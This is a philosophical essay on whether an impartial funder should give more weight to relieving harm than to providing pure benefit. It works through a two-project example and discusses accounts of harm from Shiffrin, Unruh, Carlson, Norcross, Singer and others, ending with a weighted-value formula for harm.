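# Relieving harm and providing benefit as reasons for funding projects

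## Two projects and the idea of impartial allocation

Charities, foundations and governments often have to choose between removing something bad from people's lives, such as by funding a ward for patients in severe pain, and adding something good to lives that already go well, such as by building a park in a comfortable town. It can seem right to fund the ward first even if the park would produce a larger total gain in well-being. Philosophers disagree about whether it is right, and about how much larger the gain from the park would have to be to justify funding it instead. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford lists the underlying question, whether to evaluate benefits and harms asymmetrically, among its open problems.

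Harm relief means removing, reducing or averting a bad condition that someone is in or would otherwise be in. A "pure benefit", a term from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, is a gain in well-being that does not remove or avert any harm. Philosophers disagree about how to define harm, and the line between harm relief and pure benefit depends on the definition, but some cases fall fairly clearly on either side.

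### The example and the scale

Suppose a funder has money for one of two projects, which cost the same.

| | People | Before | After | Gain per person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project R | 100 | −6 | −1 | 5 | 500 |
| Project B | 1,000 | +4 | +5 | 1 | 1,000 |

R might be a treatment that turns a severe chronic illness into a mild one, and B might be the park. Both are certain to work, and neither affects anyone outside its own group or changes who lives or who is born.

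The numbers measure well-being, meaning how well things go for a person, over some fixed period such as a year. Zero is the neutral level: above it the year is good for the person, below it the year is bad for her. A year at −6 is, roughly, one she would have reason to skip if skipping it cost her nothing else. R's patients are still slightly below zero after treatment. (Theories about population size also use a neutral or "critical" level, as the Global Priorities Institute notes, to mark off lives that there is reason not to create. Since R and B create nobody, that use of the term can wait.)

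The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that a unit is the same size all along the scale, so that going from −6 to −5 improves a person's year exactly as much as going from +4 to +5. The second is that a unit is the same size for different people. Nobody can measure whether either is true, and both are open to dispute, but they separate the moral question from the question of measurement. The table already reflects the judgement, which may well be right, that escape from agony is worth far more to a person than a nicer park, because it counts the first gain as five units and the second as one. The open question is whether relief should count for more *after* the units have been set to reflect how much each change matters to the person who undergoes it.

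Aggregate benefit is the sum of everyone's gains in well-being, measured in one unit and with no moral weights. R gives 100 people 5 units each, for a total of 500, and B gives 1,000 people 1 unit each, for a total of 1,000. B's total is twice R's, so B ranks higher on a plain sum. A theory's break-even ratio is how many times larger B's total must be than R's for the theory to rank the projects equally. For the plain sum that ratio is 1, so the projects would tie if B reached only 500 people. A theory that ranks R first in this example must have a break-even ratio above 2, or hold that no ratio is high enough.

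The sum does not depend on the neutral level or on how the gains are distributed. If 10 were added to every level in the table, R would take people from 4 to 9 and B would take people from 14 to 15, but the gains and the verdict would stay the same. Similarly, 1,000 units for one person would count as much as one unit each for 1,000 people. Anyone who thinks R should win has to appeal to something the sum leaves out. R's people are below zero, they are worse off than B's people both before and after, and each of them gains five times as much. These facts occur together in this example but need not in others, and much of the disagreement between moral theories is about which of them matters.

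### Two meanings of impartiality

Here, an impartial allocator is a funder that gives equal consideration to everyone affected and has no special ties or debts to any of them. A parent choosing between her own child and a stranger's is not an impartial allocator, and neither is a company deciding what to do for people it has injured. The Global Priorities Institute similarly describes its own standpoint as taking everyone's interests into account with no presumption about which causes are important, but it does not assume that all of ethics is impartial. Personal interests and duties to one's own community may properly guide much of daily life.

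Equal consideration rules out choosing R on the grounds that the patients are compatriots, or B on the grounds that the trustees like parks. It is less clear what equal consideration supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* distinguishes impartiality in the broadest sense, which is a formal notion, from moral impartiality, which is substantive and the subject of considerable dispute. The dispute matters in practice for R and B because two respectable uses of the word favor different projects.

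In one sense, impartiality means that equal benefits count equally, whoever receives them. Chappell (2015), in *Against “Saving Lives”*, defends a version of this for medicine. In the example, Alice, Brian and Cody will all die without a rare drug, and there is enough either for Alice alone or for Brian and Cody together. Alice would live another twenty years with the drug, while Brian and Cody, who also have cancer, would live five years each. Chappell would give it to Alice, since twenty years is more than ten. On this account, equal concern means weighing people's interests in proportion to their size, and treating one extra year for one person as equal to twenty for another would overweight the first person's interests. The same reasoning seems to favor B over R, because every unit counts the same and B has more of them.

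Chappell's own claim is more careful than that. He borrows a case from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which two children have the same disease, but one is dying and the other is only uncomfortable. A parent who tosses a coin to decide who gets the last dose of medicine fails to show them equal concern. But Chappell allows in a footnote that a coin toss might be perfectly fair if the prize were a rare toy that one child would enjoy more than the other. He takes no stand on whether harms and benefits are symmetrical, and says he does not need to, because postponing death is plausibly a way of preventing harm. In another footnote, he leaves room for giving extra weight to the worse off. So getting from equal concern to B requires a further premise, that a unit of pure benefit has the same moral weight as a unit of relief, and Chappell did not argue for it.

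The other use comes from humanitarian work. Impartiality is one of the seven principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the current wording in *Our Fundamental Principles*. The movement helps people whatever their nationality, race, religion, class or politics, relieves suffering according to need alone, and undertakes "to give priority to the most urgent cases of distress." A funder who is impartial in this sense chooses R without calculating anything, because priority for relief is part of the definition.

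*The Fundamental Principles of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (2015), an ICRC leaflet, splits the principle of impartiality into three ideas: non-discrimination; proportionality, which means that those in greatest need receive help first; and impartiality proper, which means that personal feelings must not influence decisions. In his earlier commentary on the 1965 text, *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, Jean Pictet called the heading "impartiality" a mistake. For Pictet, impartiality is a quality of the person who applies a rule, and it consists in applying the rule without taking sides. The priority for urgent distress is part of the rule itself, which is equal help for equal suffering and, where suffering is unequal, help in proportion to it, with an allowance for urgency. He gives the example of a walker who has two pieces of bread and meets two travellers,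 one of whom has just eaten. Both pieces should go to the hungry one.

If Pictet is right, as he seems to be, a funder who adds up units and a relief worker who goes to the worst cases can be equally impartial while applying different rules, so neither can win the argument by appealing to impartiality. The Red Cross rule also can't prove much about R and B, because the 1965 text says that the movement endeavours "only to relieve suffering", which excludes a project like B from the comparison. Pictet defends this limit partly on the practical grounds that the Red Cross cannot take up every benevolent activity and would scatter its efforts if it tried. He says in the same commentary that modern humanitarianism also has "more positive aims", including the greatest possible happiness for the greatest number. An organisation with a limited mandate may leave parks to others, but a funder who could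 pay for either project needs a reason for preferring relief.

### Causing harm and leaving it unrelieved

Most people accept that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them by the same amount. This is not a reason to put R before B, though it may seem to be one because R deals with harm and B with benefit.

The argument conflates two duties that medical ethics separates. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Beneficence covers duties to do good to others, including relieving harm that one had no part in causing. Pictet draws the same contrast in humanitarian law, where to *respect* people is to abstain from hurting or threatening them, and to *protect* them is to preserve them from evils to which they may be exposed. The widely shared judgement about harm is about causing it. But a funder who picks B does not cause the harm to R's 100 patients, who were at −6 before the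 decision and would be at −6 if the funder had never existed.

Project C, a variant of B, would also raise 1,000 people from +4 to +5, but building it would poison the water of 100 others and take them from −1 to −6. Going ahead with C leaves 100 people at −6 and 1,000 at +5, the same result as choosing B over R. Calling C off leaves 100 people at −1 and 1,000 at +4, the same result as choosing R over B. Someone who judges acts by outcomes alone will therefore treat the two choices alike. Everyone else has a reason against C that doesn't apply to B, which is that C poisons people. They can consistently reject C outright and still be undecided between R and B.

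The funder is assumed to have harmed no one, which may not be true of real funders. If the funder had made the 100 patients ill, it would owe them something for that. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Beneficence*, class such debts under restorative justice, which gives people their due for past wrongs. A project can also injure people as a side effect, in which case non-maleficence bears on it directly. Neither consideration applies to an impartial allocator choosing between R and B, whose only reasons for funding either project are reasons of beneficence.

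Accounts of beneficence differ on whether it favours relief. Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, uses the widest notion, on which a beneficent person promotes the good of others or welfare more generally, and this does not distinguish R from B. DeGrazia and Millum also begin evenly, treating being benefited as the converse of being harmed, so that a person benefits when she ends up better off than she would otherwise have been. They then distinguish three duties. Special duties attach to roles and relationships, and an impartial allocator has none towards these people. The duty of rescue is a duty to provide large benefits at sufficiently little sacrifice to oneself. It depends on the size of the benefit and makes no reference to harm, though five units per person is a better candidate for "large" than one. The third is an imperfect duty to assist individuals *in need*, which leaves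 the agent discretion over how and when to fulfil it. The words "in need" favour R, but a definition cannot establish how many units of pure benefit a unit of met need is worth.

Some philosophers hold that positive duties of assistance are weaker than negative duties of non-interference. Barrett discusses Jessica Flanigan's view that only negative duties are enforceable, and objects that it would make the duty to save a drowning child unenforceable. We don't need to settle this dispute to compare R and B, because both projects are forms of assistance and a general discount on assistance would weaken the case for each equally.

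### Singer's principle

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), the source of the drowning child example, is the best-known modern argument about giving, and it is framed in terms of preventing bad things. Singer wrote it while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid and had already spent more than £275 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Australia's aid was less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house. These contrasts are roughly of the same kind as the one between R and B.

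Singer's principle is that if people can prevent something bad from happening without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes. The principle takes no account of distance, and Singer thinks any principle of impartiality requires this. Ordinary judgement is less impartial. The preface to the book edition, Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (2016), reports an experiment in which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his student Jay Musen asked people to imagine a typhoon in a developing country. When respondents imagined themselves near the devastated coast, 68 per cent said they had a moral obligation to donate. When they imagined sitting at home while a friend there showed them the same scenes by phone, 34 per cent said so.

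Copies of Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* differ on whether its principle also covers promoting good. In the 1972 journal text, Singer says that the principle requires people "only to prevent what is bad, and not to promote what is good". The 2016 edition and at least one university's web copy omit the "not". The journal text must be right, because without the "not" the word "only" makes little sense and the sentence would conflict with two later passages. In one, Singer mentions the possibility that making other people as happy as possible is good but not wrong to omit. In the other, he replies to the complaint that some forms of utilitarianism would have everyone working full time to increase the balance of happiness over misery. He says his own position would not always lead there, because his argument would not apply in a world with no preventable evils.

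Promoting good still matters indirectly, because Singer counts failing to promote a moral good as a sacrifice of comparable importance when that good is comparable in significance to the bad thing prevented. A large enough good can therefore cancel the duty to prevent something bad, although it can never create a duty of its own.

Oddly, this principle can oblige the funder to choose R but never B, even if the park served a million people. The funder ought to choose R if one extra unit for each of 1,000 comfortable people is not comparable in significance to lifting 100 people from −6 to −1. If it is comparable, the principle does not apply, and Singer's argument permits either choice. Singer also states a more moderate version, though he thinks the stronger one is correct. The moderate version requires preventing only *very* bad things, and only when this can be done without sacrificing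 anything morally significant. It would not require the funder to choose R, since 1,000 units of well-being are surely significant.

Singer left promoting good out of his premise because he wanted the premise to be hard to reject. He gives no reason to think that a good matters less than an equally large bad, so this is not an argument that relief outweighs benefit. The narrower premise was enough for the case of famine, because new clothes matter so little compared with a life. He also didn't have to say where preventing bad ends and promoting good begins, since starvation and drowning are clearly bad.

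## When an effect counts as relieving harm and when as providing benefit

Whether R counts as harm relief and B as pure benefit depends on what makes someone's condition a harm. Philosophers have four main answers to this question. The answers differ mostly in their baseline, which is the state one compares the person's condition with.

Much of this literature is about what it takes for one person to harm another, which is a separate question from whether someone is in a harmed state. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) illustrates the difference with an example in which Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Whether Ann has harmed Bob depends on what she did, but Bob would be in the same harmed state if the stone had fallen off a cliff. An impartial allocator didn't cause the harm, so what matters for R and B is the state people are in.

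### Worse off than one would have been

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson (2018) thinks this is probably the most widely held account, and takes it to be about overall harm. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has probably benefited you overall, though they harmed you in one respect.

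Under this definition, R and B both count as benefits. Without R the patients would have stayed at −6, so R benefits each of them by 5. Without B the residents would have stayed at +4, so B benefits each of them by 1. Relief is a kind of benefit, and nothing in the definition separates R's 500 units from B's 1,000. The neutral level doesn't affect the classification either. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a set of teaching notes, someone who ends up at 421 but would otherwise have had 422 is harmed, while someone who ends up at 0 but would otherwise have had −5 benefits.

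The patients would have been better off without the illness, but this does not restore R's special standing, because the residents would also have been better off without the funder's decision to turn down the park. Choosing R harms 1,000 people by one unit each if the funder would otherwise have chosen B, and choosing B harms 100 people by five units each if it would otherwise have chosen R. A funder trying to do the least harm in this sense would pick B, which does 500 units of harm, over R, which does 1,000.

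Most people would say that the residents suffer no harm and merely miss out on something. Unruh makes this objection with a case from Purves, in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not tried the clubs, so the account implies that he suffers harm. The account can also miss real harms. In Carlson's example, you break my nose with your fist, but if you hadn't, someone would have hit me with a baseball bat and injured me more, so the account implies that your punch benefits me.

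Carlson has a further objection, which matters to anyone who wants to give harm extra weight. Suppose you can throw a dart at board 1 and win $1,000, or at board 2 and win $100. A thin ring around board 1 is worth $1,200, but you can't hit it on purpose. If your throw had missed board 1, it would have landed in the ring, and if it had missed board 2, you would have won nothing. On this account, hitting board 1 therefore harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, although you have no reason to prefer board 2. If Carlson is right, harm as this account defines it is not a reliable guide to what there is reason to avoid.

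### Norcross and Eggleston on whether any act really harms

It is unclear what would have happened "otherwise", and in *Morality by Degrees* (2020) the philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes from this that there are no fundamental facts of the form "this act harms this person". On his view, an act only leaves someone worse off than one alternative would have, and it may leave them better off than another would have. Eggleston sets out Norcross's argument and replies to it in *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025).

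In Norcross's main case, a woman sits in front of a hundred buttons. If she presses none, a victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 slightly reduces the agony, button 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. She presses 99. If the baseline is what would have happened had she done nothing or not been there, she has benefited him. Norcross finds this conclusion unacceptable because she could have pressed 0.

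Another baseline is the closest possible world in which the agent does not act as she did, but then whether an act counts as a harm or a benefit depends on the agent's character. Suppose that Bobby Knight, a basketball coach with a famous temper, chokes a woman who has irritated him, and that he would have assaulted her even more violently if he hadn't choked her. On this baseline, the choking benefits her. Eggleston agrees that this is preposterous and gives up this version.

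Norcross proposes that to harm someone is to leave them worse off than the *appropriate* alternative would have, and that the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but as an undutiful son he deserves nothing. People discussing his plans for the whole estate may be correct in saying that the will harmed him, and people discussing how little he deserves may be correct in saying that it benefited him.

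Eggleston replies that pressing 99 does benefit the victim, although only a monster would choose it. He supports this by reversing the case. Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure if Angela presses nothing, and she presses a button that takes a little of it away. She seems to harm him slightly, even though she leaves him with nearly all of it. Eggleston also adds eleven buttons to the original case, ten of which would make the agony worse than doing nothing. Pressing 99 now looks even more like a benefit, and it would be strange if adding options that nobody uses had turned it from a harm into a benefit.

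His more general objection is that competent speakers know that "I" and "here" change their reference with the speaker and the place, but nobody seems to have noticed that "harm" works like this. On Norcross's view, someone could truly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and that was true, but the act was not a harming."

Eggleston's argument about the word "harm" seems stronger than Norcross's, but it does not help R. On either baseline Eggleston defends, R still benefits its patients by 5 each and B still benefits its residents by 1 each. The only change is that choosing one project no longer harms the other group, since an idle or absent funder would have given them nothing anyway. If Norcross is right instead, a funder that gave extra weight to harm could rank the projects differently depending on which alternative its trustees had in mind. Norcross would not recommend giving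 harm extra weight, since, as Carlson notes, he denies that judgements of harm make any distinctive contribution to reasons for action.

The dispute is also about acts. The victim of button 99 is in agony whichever philosopher is right about the woman who pressed it, and a doctor who gave the victim morphine would relieve that agony.

Ben Bradley, another critic, has suggested that the notion of harm should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance chemists once thought burning released. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, reply that an event harms someone just when it adversely affects her well-being. This gives sensible results for the golf clubs and the punch, but they don't analyze "adversely affects", so their account is little help to a funder trying to distinguish relieving harm from providing benefit.

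### Worse off than before

On the historical account, also called the temporal account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was earlier. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, prefers this to the counterfactual account. One of his examples is an American court case in which two separately started fires joined and burned down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the owner is no worse off than he would have been with only one fire, but he is worse off than he was before.

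On the historical account, neither R nor B causes harm, because neither makes anyone worse off than before. Whether R *relieves* harm depends on the patients' histories. Suppose 60 of them fell ill as adults and 40 were born with the illness. R restores part of what the 60 have lost, so 300 of its units relieve harm. The other 40 have never been better off than −6, so they are not in a harmed state and their 200 units count as benefit, even though they have the same symptoms as the 60 and gain as much from the same drug. Unruh considers cases like theirs the most serious problem for the historical account.

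Another apparent problem is the case of a mother who drugs her son so that he stays as ill as he already is. Johansson and Risberg point out that he is no worse off after the drug than just before it, though she has plainly harmed him. Unruh's answer to a similar case is that the patient is worse off than he was before he fell ill, and that prolonging his illness makes this harm more severe. That seems right, but it depends on how far back we choose to look. If the residents of B's town had been at +5 ten years ago, before a developer built on the meadow, the park would count as relief too.

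### Badly off

On non-comparative accounts, a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state, however she came to be in it and whether or not she was, or could have been, better off. *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (Shiffrin 2012) describes the bad state as a condition so foreign to the person that it creates a serious gulf or conflict between her will and her body, experience or circumstances. Elizabeth Harman's version, as Shiffrin describes it, covers disease, deformity, pain, premature death and other states that are worse in some respect than a healthy bodily state.

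These accounts count R as relief and B as benefit, as the ordinary meanings of those words suggest. R's patients are in a bad state at −6 and a less bad one at −1, so R removes most of a harm. B's residents are not in a bad state before or after, provided that nothing within their lives counts as one, so B is a pure benefit. Part of Shiffrin's case against comparative accounts is that they cannot explain why relieving harm seems to matter more than providing comparable benefits.

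One objection in Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) is that a mouse probably has no will, and a man so severely depressed that he wants nothing at all may have no wishes for his condition to conflict with, yet both can suffer harm. This objection matters to funders of treatment for severe depression. Rabenberg suggests a broader version, on which each component of well-being, such as health or friendship, has its own threshold of acceptability, and harm is falling below one of them. But if a doctor moves a patient from 10 units below a threshold to 5 units below it, this version implies that the patient is still harmed afterwards, which Rabenberg thinks is implausible.

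R's patients are in almost exactly that position. Harman replies that the patient is still in a bad state but the doctor hasn't harmed him, because she has only kept him out of a worse one. Rabenberg doubts that this reply works in every case. If a magician replaces someone's torn-off arm with a new one that often hurts and falls asleep, the magician has caused a new bad state but hasn't harmed him. The objection is less damaging for a funder than it looks, because it concerns whether we should call the patients "harmed" after treatment. Nobody in the dispute denies that they needed treatment or that more of it would help.

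The opposite case is more difficult. Unruh describes a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent and nothing about her state is bad, but it seems odd to deny that the drug harmed her.

### Unruh's hybrid account

Unruh combines two of these accounts. On her view, a person suffers harm if she has ill-being, meaning that her welfare is below a neutral level, or if her well-being is lower than before. The patients born with R's illness meet the first condition and the professor meets the second. Unruh defines benefit similarly, as having well-being or having less ill-being than before.

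So someone can be in a harmed and a benefited state at once. In Unruh's example, a fairy reduces Cinderella's very painful toothache but does not cure it, so she still has ill-being, but less than before. The same is true of R's patients at −1, while B's residents are only in a benefited state. Another pair of Unruh's cases is closer to the funder's choice. If Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, he suffers harm, but if she stops a van bringing his Christmas present, he merely fails to receive a benefit. Declining R is like the ambulance not arriving, and declining B is like the present not arriving, except that the funder has not stopped either vehicle.

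The clause about losses creates a problem for the funder, however. If the town's old park burned down last year and took everyone from +5 to +4, rebuilding it relieves a harm, while building the same park in an identical town that never had one is a pure benefit. The account also affects temporary projects. Critics raised the case of Cesar, whose well-being rises from 0 to 10 when he takes a pill and then settles at 1. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) accepts that Cesar suffers a harm when the effect wears off, though the pill does not harm him. By the same reasoning, if B's funding ran out after a year and the residents went back to +4, they would suffer a harm, and paying for a second year would avert it. A funder could therefore turn any pure benefit into harm relief by starting it and then considering whether to renew.

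Unruh's reason for treating losses differently from missed benefits is that losses generally ground claims to compensation. That is a good reason when someone is liable for the loss. An impartial allocator owes these people nothing, so it is hard to see why it should care whether the town once had a park, as long as the residents' gain is the same. (If people grieve for what they have lost, the grief makes their present lives worse and the levels should already reflect it.)

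Unruh also warns against adding ill-being and lost well-being together. Suppose Ann's well-being has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. If we subtracted Ann's remaining 5 units from the 10 she lost, her overall harm would be 5 and she would count as being as badly off as Bob, which is plainly wrong. A funder who uses the hybrid account therefore needs a separate total for each kind of harm.

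### Lost money, injured survivors and death

The accounts give these verdicts on some common test cases.

| | Counterfactual | Historical | Shiffrin's non-comparative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| A billionaire loses $1,000 | Harm, if she is any worse off | Harm, if she is any worse off | No harm | Harm, if she is any worse off |
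| A billionaire breaks a leg | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| A rescuer breaks a drowning person's arm | Benefit overall, harm in one respect | Harm in one respect | Harm | Harm |
| Someone with a good future dies painlessly | Harm | Disputed | Harm, on an extended view of a life | Disputed |

The billionaire example is from Shiffrin, who thinks it counts against comparative accounts that they class a trivial loss from a vast fortune as a harm. Rabenberg finds her verdict strange. He says the billionaire would surely have been harmed if a thief had taken the money, and that theft only adds a wrong to the loss. He suspects that Shiffrin is moved by the thought that redistributing undeserved wealth should not automatically count as harming the rich, and he replies that it does harm them but may well be justified. Both positions are coherent, but Rabenberg's creates a problem for anyone who wants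 relieving harm to have priority. If losing the $1,000 is a harm, replacing it relieves harm, and nobody would put that ahead of giving the same happiness to people who have never had any money.

A billionaire with a broken leg may still be doing very well overall, yet the broken leg is a harm to her. Shiffrin uses this case to argue against accounts that count a condition as harm only when a person's interests as a whole fall below some minimum.

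According to the MIT notes, the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the rescuer did not genuinely harm the person by breaking the arm, because being saved outweighed the injury. Perry discusses a related case of Feinberg's, in which a taxi driver carelessly crashes and breaks his passenger's leg, and the passenger misses a flight on which everyone dies. On the counterfactual account, the passenger has suffered no harm overall, though he is in hospital with a broken leg. Shiffrin's treatment of amputation seems better. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life may be fully justified, but the missing leg still gives others strong reasons to provide pain relief and an artificial limb. A charity that supplies artificial limbs is relieving harm even if every amputation left the patient better off than she would have been without it.

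Death is the hardest case for accounts on which harm requires a bad state, because on the usual view a dead person has no level of well-being, and so can't have one that is below zero or lower than before. Johansson and Risberg object that if harming means causing an intrinsically bad state, painless killing is harmless. Together with Carlson, they make a similar objection to the hybrid account. The counterfactual account easily counts death as a harm when the rest of someone's life would have been good, since dying makes her lifetime total of well-being lower than it would have been.

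Unruh offers three replies. One is to concede that, strictly speaking, death prevents a benefit, namely the rest of a good life, and to say that we are inclined to call it a harm because killing is a grave wrong. Another, which draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that a person's prospects are part of how well off she is now, so losing them makes her life worse than it was. Unruh also mentions the option of following Harman and listing death among the bad states. Shiffrin says that a person's life can extend beyond her bodily existence, and that death is an extreme harm because it makes it impossible to carry out her will, instead of merely obstructing it.

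The choice can change which project a funder picks. Suppose a project would save ten people from dying painlessly tonight, and each would live another ten years at +4 a year, for a total of 400 units. If death only prevents benefits, the project only provides benefits, like the park. A funder who counted each unit of relief double would then rather spend the money on removing 201 units' worth of headaches, which would count as 402. Few people would accept that. Chappell's remark that postponing death is plausibly a way of preventing harm is easy to agree with, but a funder who relies on it needs an account of harm that makes it true.

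Gardner (2021), in *What Is Harming?*, defines a harm as the presence of something intrinsically bad for a person or the absence of something intrinsically good for her. This definition covers death. Taken literally, it also covers the missing park, since the residents lack the enjoyment it would give them, so B would relieve harm too. If death counts as a harm because of the goods it takes away, it is hard to avoid counting the lack of any other good as a harm. A funder may do better to list death as a separate harm.

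### A bad thing within a life and a life that is bad overall

The billionaire's broken leg is a bad thing in a good life. Woodard's *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being* develops this distinction between having bad things in a life and having a bad life from a passage in which Shelly Kagan says that the presence of bad things makes a life go "badly, or less well". In Woodard's example, Laila breaks her arm on Tuesday. Her pain is bad for her and makes her Tuesday worse, but she may enjoy herself enough in other ways for Tuesday to be a good day overall.

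The absence of something good is different again. Ash usually loves chocolate, but one day his sense of taste fails and he gets no pleasure from it. This makes his day worse than it would have been, but adds nothing bad to it. Woodard separates the two cases using the idea of a neutral feature, which in itself makes no difference to how well a life goes. A bad is a feature that makes a life worse than it would be with a neutral feature in its place. Laila's pain is therefore a bad, while Ash's tasteless chocolate is only the absence of a good.

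The table gives overall levels for R and B, not how each project produces its gains. Suppose that B is a hay fever clinic instead of a park, and still takes the same 1,000 people from +4 to +5, but by stopping their sneezing and headaches. Suppose also that R does not treat the illness but gives its 100 patients concerts and visitors they enjoy so much that their year still rises from −6 to −1. If relief means removing bad things from lives, the clinic is relief and the concerts are pure benefit. If relief means raising people who are below the neutral level, the classification is reversed.

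Ordinary usage favours the first reading, since we call treating hay fever relief even when the patient is happy. But some of R's appeal surely comes from its patients' lives going badly as a whole, which is equally true of the patients at the concert. Classifying the parts of a life can also be difficult. Woodard allows that lacking some goods, perhaps tranquillity, may itself entail something bad, such as disturbance. Company may be another such good. If living without it means being lonely, the visitors relieve harm after all, and a park where people meet might too.

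### Normal functioning

Medicine often distinguishes treatment from enhancement. A treatment restores or maintains normal functioning, and an enhancement takes someone beyond it. The baseline is how a healthy person of the same age and sex typically functions, which may differ from both the patient's own past functioning and the neutral level of well-being. R treats an illness, and its patients remain below normal health, so all of its effect counts as treatment. B's residents already function normally, so the park is closer to an enhancement, although it isn't medical.

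This baseline is attractive mainly because doctors can often apply it without measuring anyone's well-being. But it can put people whose situations seem alike into different categories. For example, two boys may both be going to grow up unusually short, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. If injections would give them the same extra height and they would be equally glad of it, a funder concerned with well-being would have no reason to favor either boy. Yet under this baseline only the first boy's injections count as treatment, because only he has a disorder.

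Of the accounts of harm, Harman's standard of a healthy bodily state comes closest to this. Shiffrin thinks the standard largely serves Harman's purposes, but she asks why harm should be limited to defects of health and says the standard probably fails to capture what is harmful about rape. She also holds that a natural or common condition can still be a harm. She counts ordinary pains, naturally contracted diseases and natural deaths as harms because the reasons to relieve them are no weaker when they apply to everyone. Frances Kamm and I. Glenn Cohen worry that her account counts too many conditions as harms.

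Shiffrin thinks surroundings can affect whether a condition is a harm, and how great a harm it is. Being deaf in a mostly hearing community is often a harm, but it might have been a much smaller one, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people widely used sign language. A sign language programme could therefore relieve the same harm as an ear operation without changing anyone's bodily functioning.

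"Normal" can also mean what people ought to have rather than what they typically have. Rabenberg reports a suggestion along these lines by Thomas Scanlon, that a person is harmed if she is worse off in some respect than it would be normal for her to be. On this reading, a disease can still be a harm when everyone has it. But applying it requires first deciding what people ought to have, and if that includes a decent park, B again counts as relieving harm.

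### What a funder has to specify

Before calling a project relief, a funder has to choose a baseline, decide whether to apply it to particular conditions or to a person's overall level, and choose a period to measure. R's patients are at −6 for the year, but many of them may have lifetime totals above zero. A funder who looked only at lifetime totals would have to class treating those patients as pure benefit, which seems a strong reason to consider shorter periods as well.

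Funders need to decide separately how to classify deaths and losses that leave people well off. Many projects will also both relieve harm and provide benefit. If the baseline is zero, the neutral level, a project that raised 100 people from −2 to +3 would provide 200 units of relief and 300 of pure benefit. Counting all 500 as relief because the recipients started below zero would treat each person's gain from 0 to +3 as relief, even though the same gain would count as pure benefit for someone who started at zero.

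The simplest specification for R and B measures each person's overall well-being for the year against a baseline set at the neutral level. All 500 of R's units then count as relief, and all 1,000 of B's count as pure benefit. The two projects therefore differ in kind, but that alone doesn't make a unit from one worth more than a unit from the other.

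## Giving relief of harm a stronger but limited weight

Someone who would fund R before B need not think that relief should always win. A more moderate view is that a unit of relief counts for more than a unit of pure benefit, but that a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. To apply this view, a funder needs a harm weight, *w*, which is the number of units of positive well-being it takes to balance one unit of negative well-being morally. The value of an outcome is then:

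value = positive well-being − *w* × negative well-being

Someone at −6 has 6 units of negative well-being, and someone at +4 has 4 units of positive well-being. R reduces its patients' total negative well-being from 600 units to 100, so it adds 500*w* to the total value. B adds 1,000 units of positive well-being, so it adds 1,000 to the total value whatever *w* is. R therefore adds more value than B if *w* is above 2, the same if *w* is 2, and less if *w* is below 2.

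When one project only relieves harm and the other only provides benefit, the break-even ratio is *w*. At a weight of 3, the park would have to serve 1,500 people to tie with R, and at a weight of 10 it would have to serve 5,000. A project that does both, such as the one that raised 100 people from −2 to +3, would be worth 200*w* + 300, or 700 at a weight of 2.

A weight of 1 gives the plain sum, so defenders of the moderate view need a reason to set *w* above 1. Anyone who uses the view to defend choosing R over B needs a reason to set *w* above 2.

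### Injuring someone for her own good

One argument for giving harm extra weight concerns patients who cannot consent. A doctor may injure an unconscious patient if that is the only way to spare her a greater harm, for example by breaking her arm to save her life. But it seems wrong to break her arm to give her a pure benefit, such as an exceptional memory, even if she would gain more from the memory than she lost from the injury. Shiffrin adds that the patient given the memory might be glad of it when she woke up and still be entitled to compensation for her arm, whereas a patient whose life the doctor had saved could not reasonably demand any.

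If benefits and harms had equal weight, a big enough benefit should justify the injury just as preventing a big enough harm does. Shiffrin also describes a weaker version of the asymmetry, in which a benefit can justify the injury but must be larger than a harm whose prevention would justify it, or in which the doctor must have a good motive and accept liability. Requiring a larger benefit resembles giving harm a weight above 1.

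These cases probably don't show that funders should give relief of harm more weight, though. They are about what justifies injuring someone without her consent, and neither R nor B injures anyone. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, suggests that we need permission because people have a right not to have others do certain things to their bodies without asking. He points out that it would be wrong to give someone a back massage without permission, even if it would be pleasant and painless. The massage does no harm, so the need for permission can't come from any special weight that harm has.

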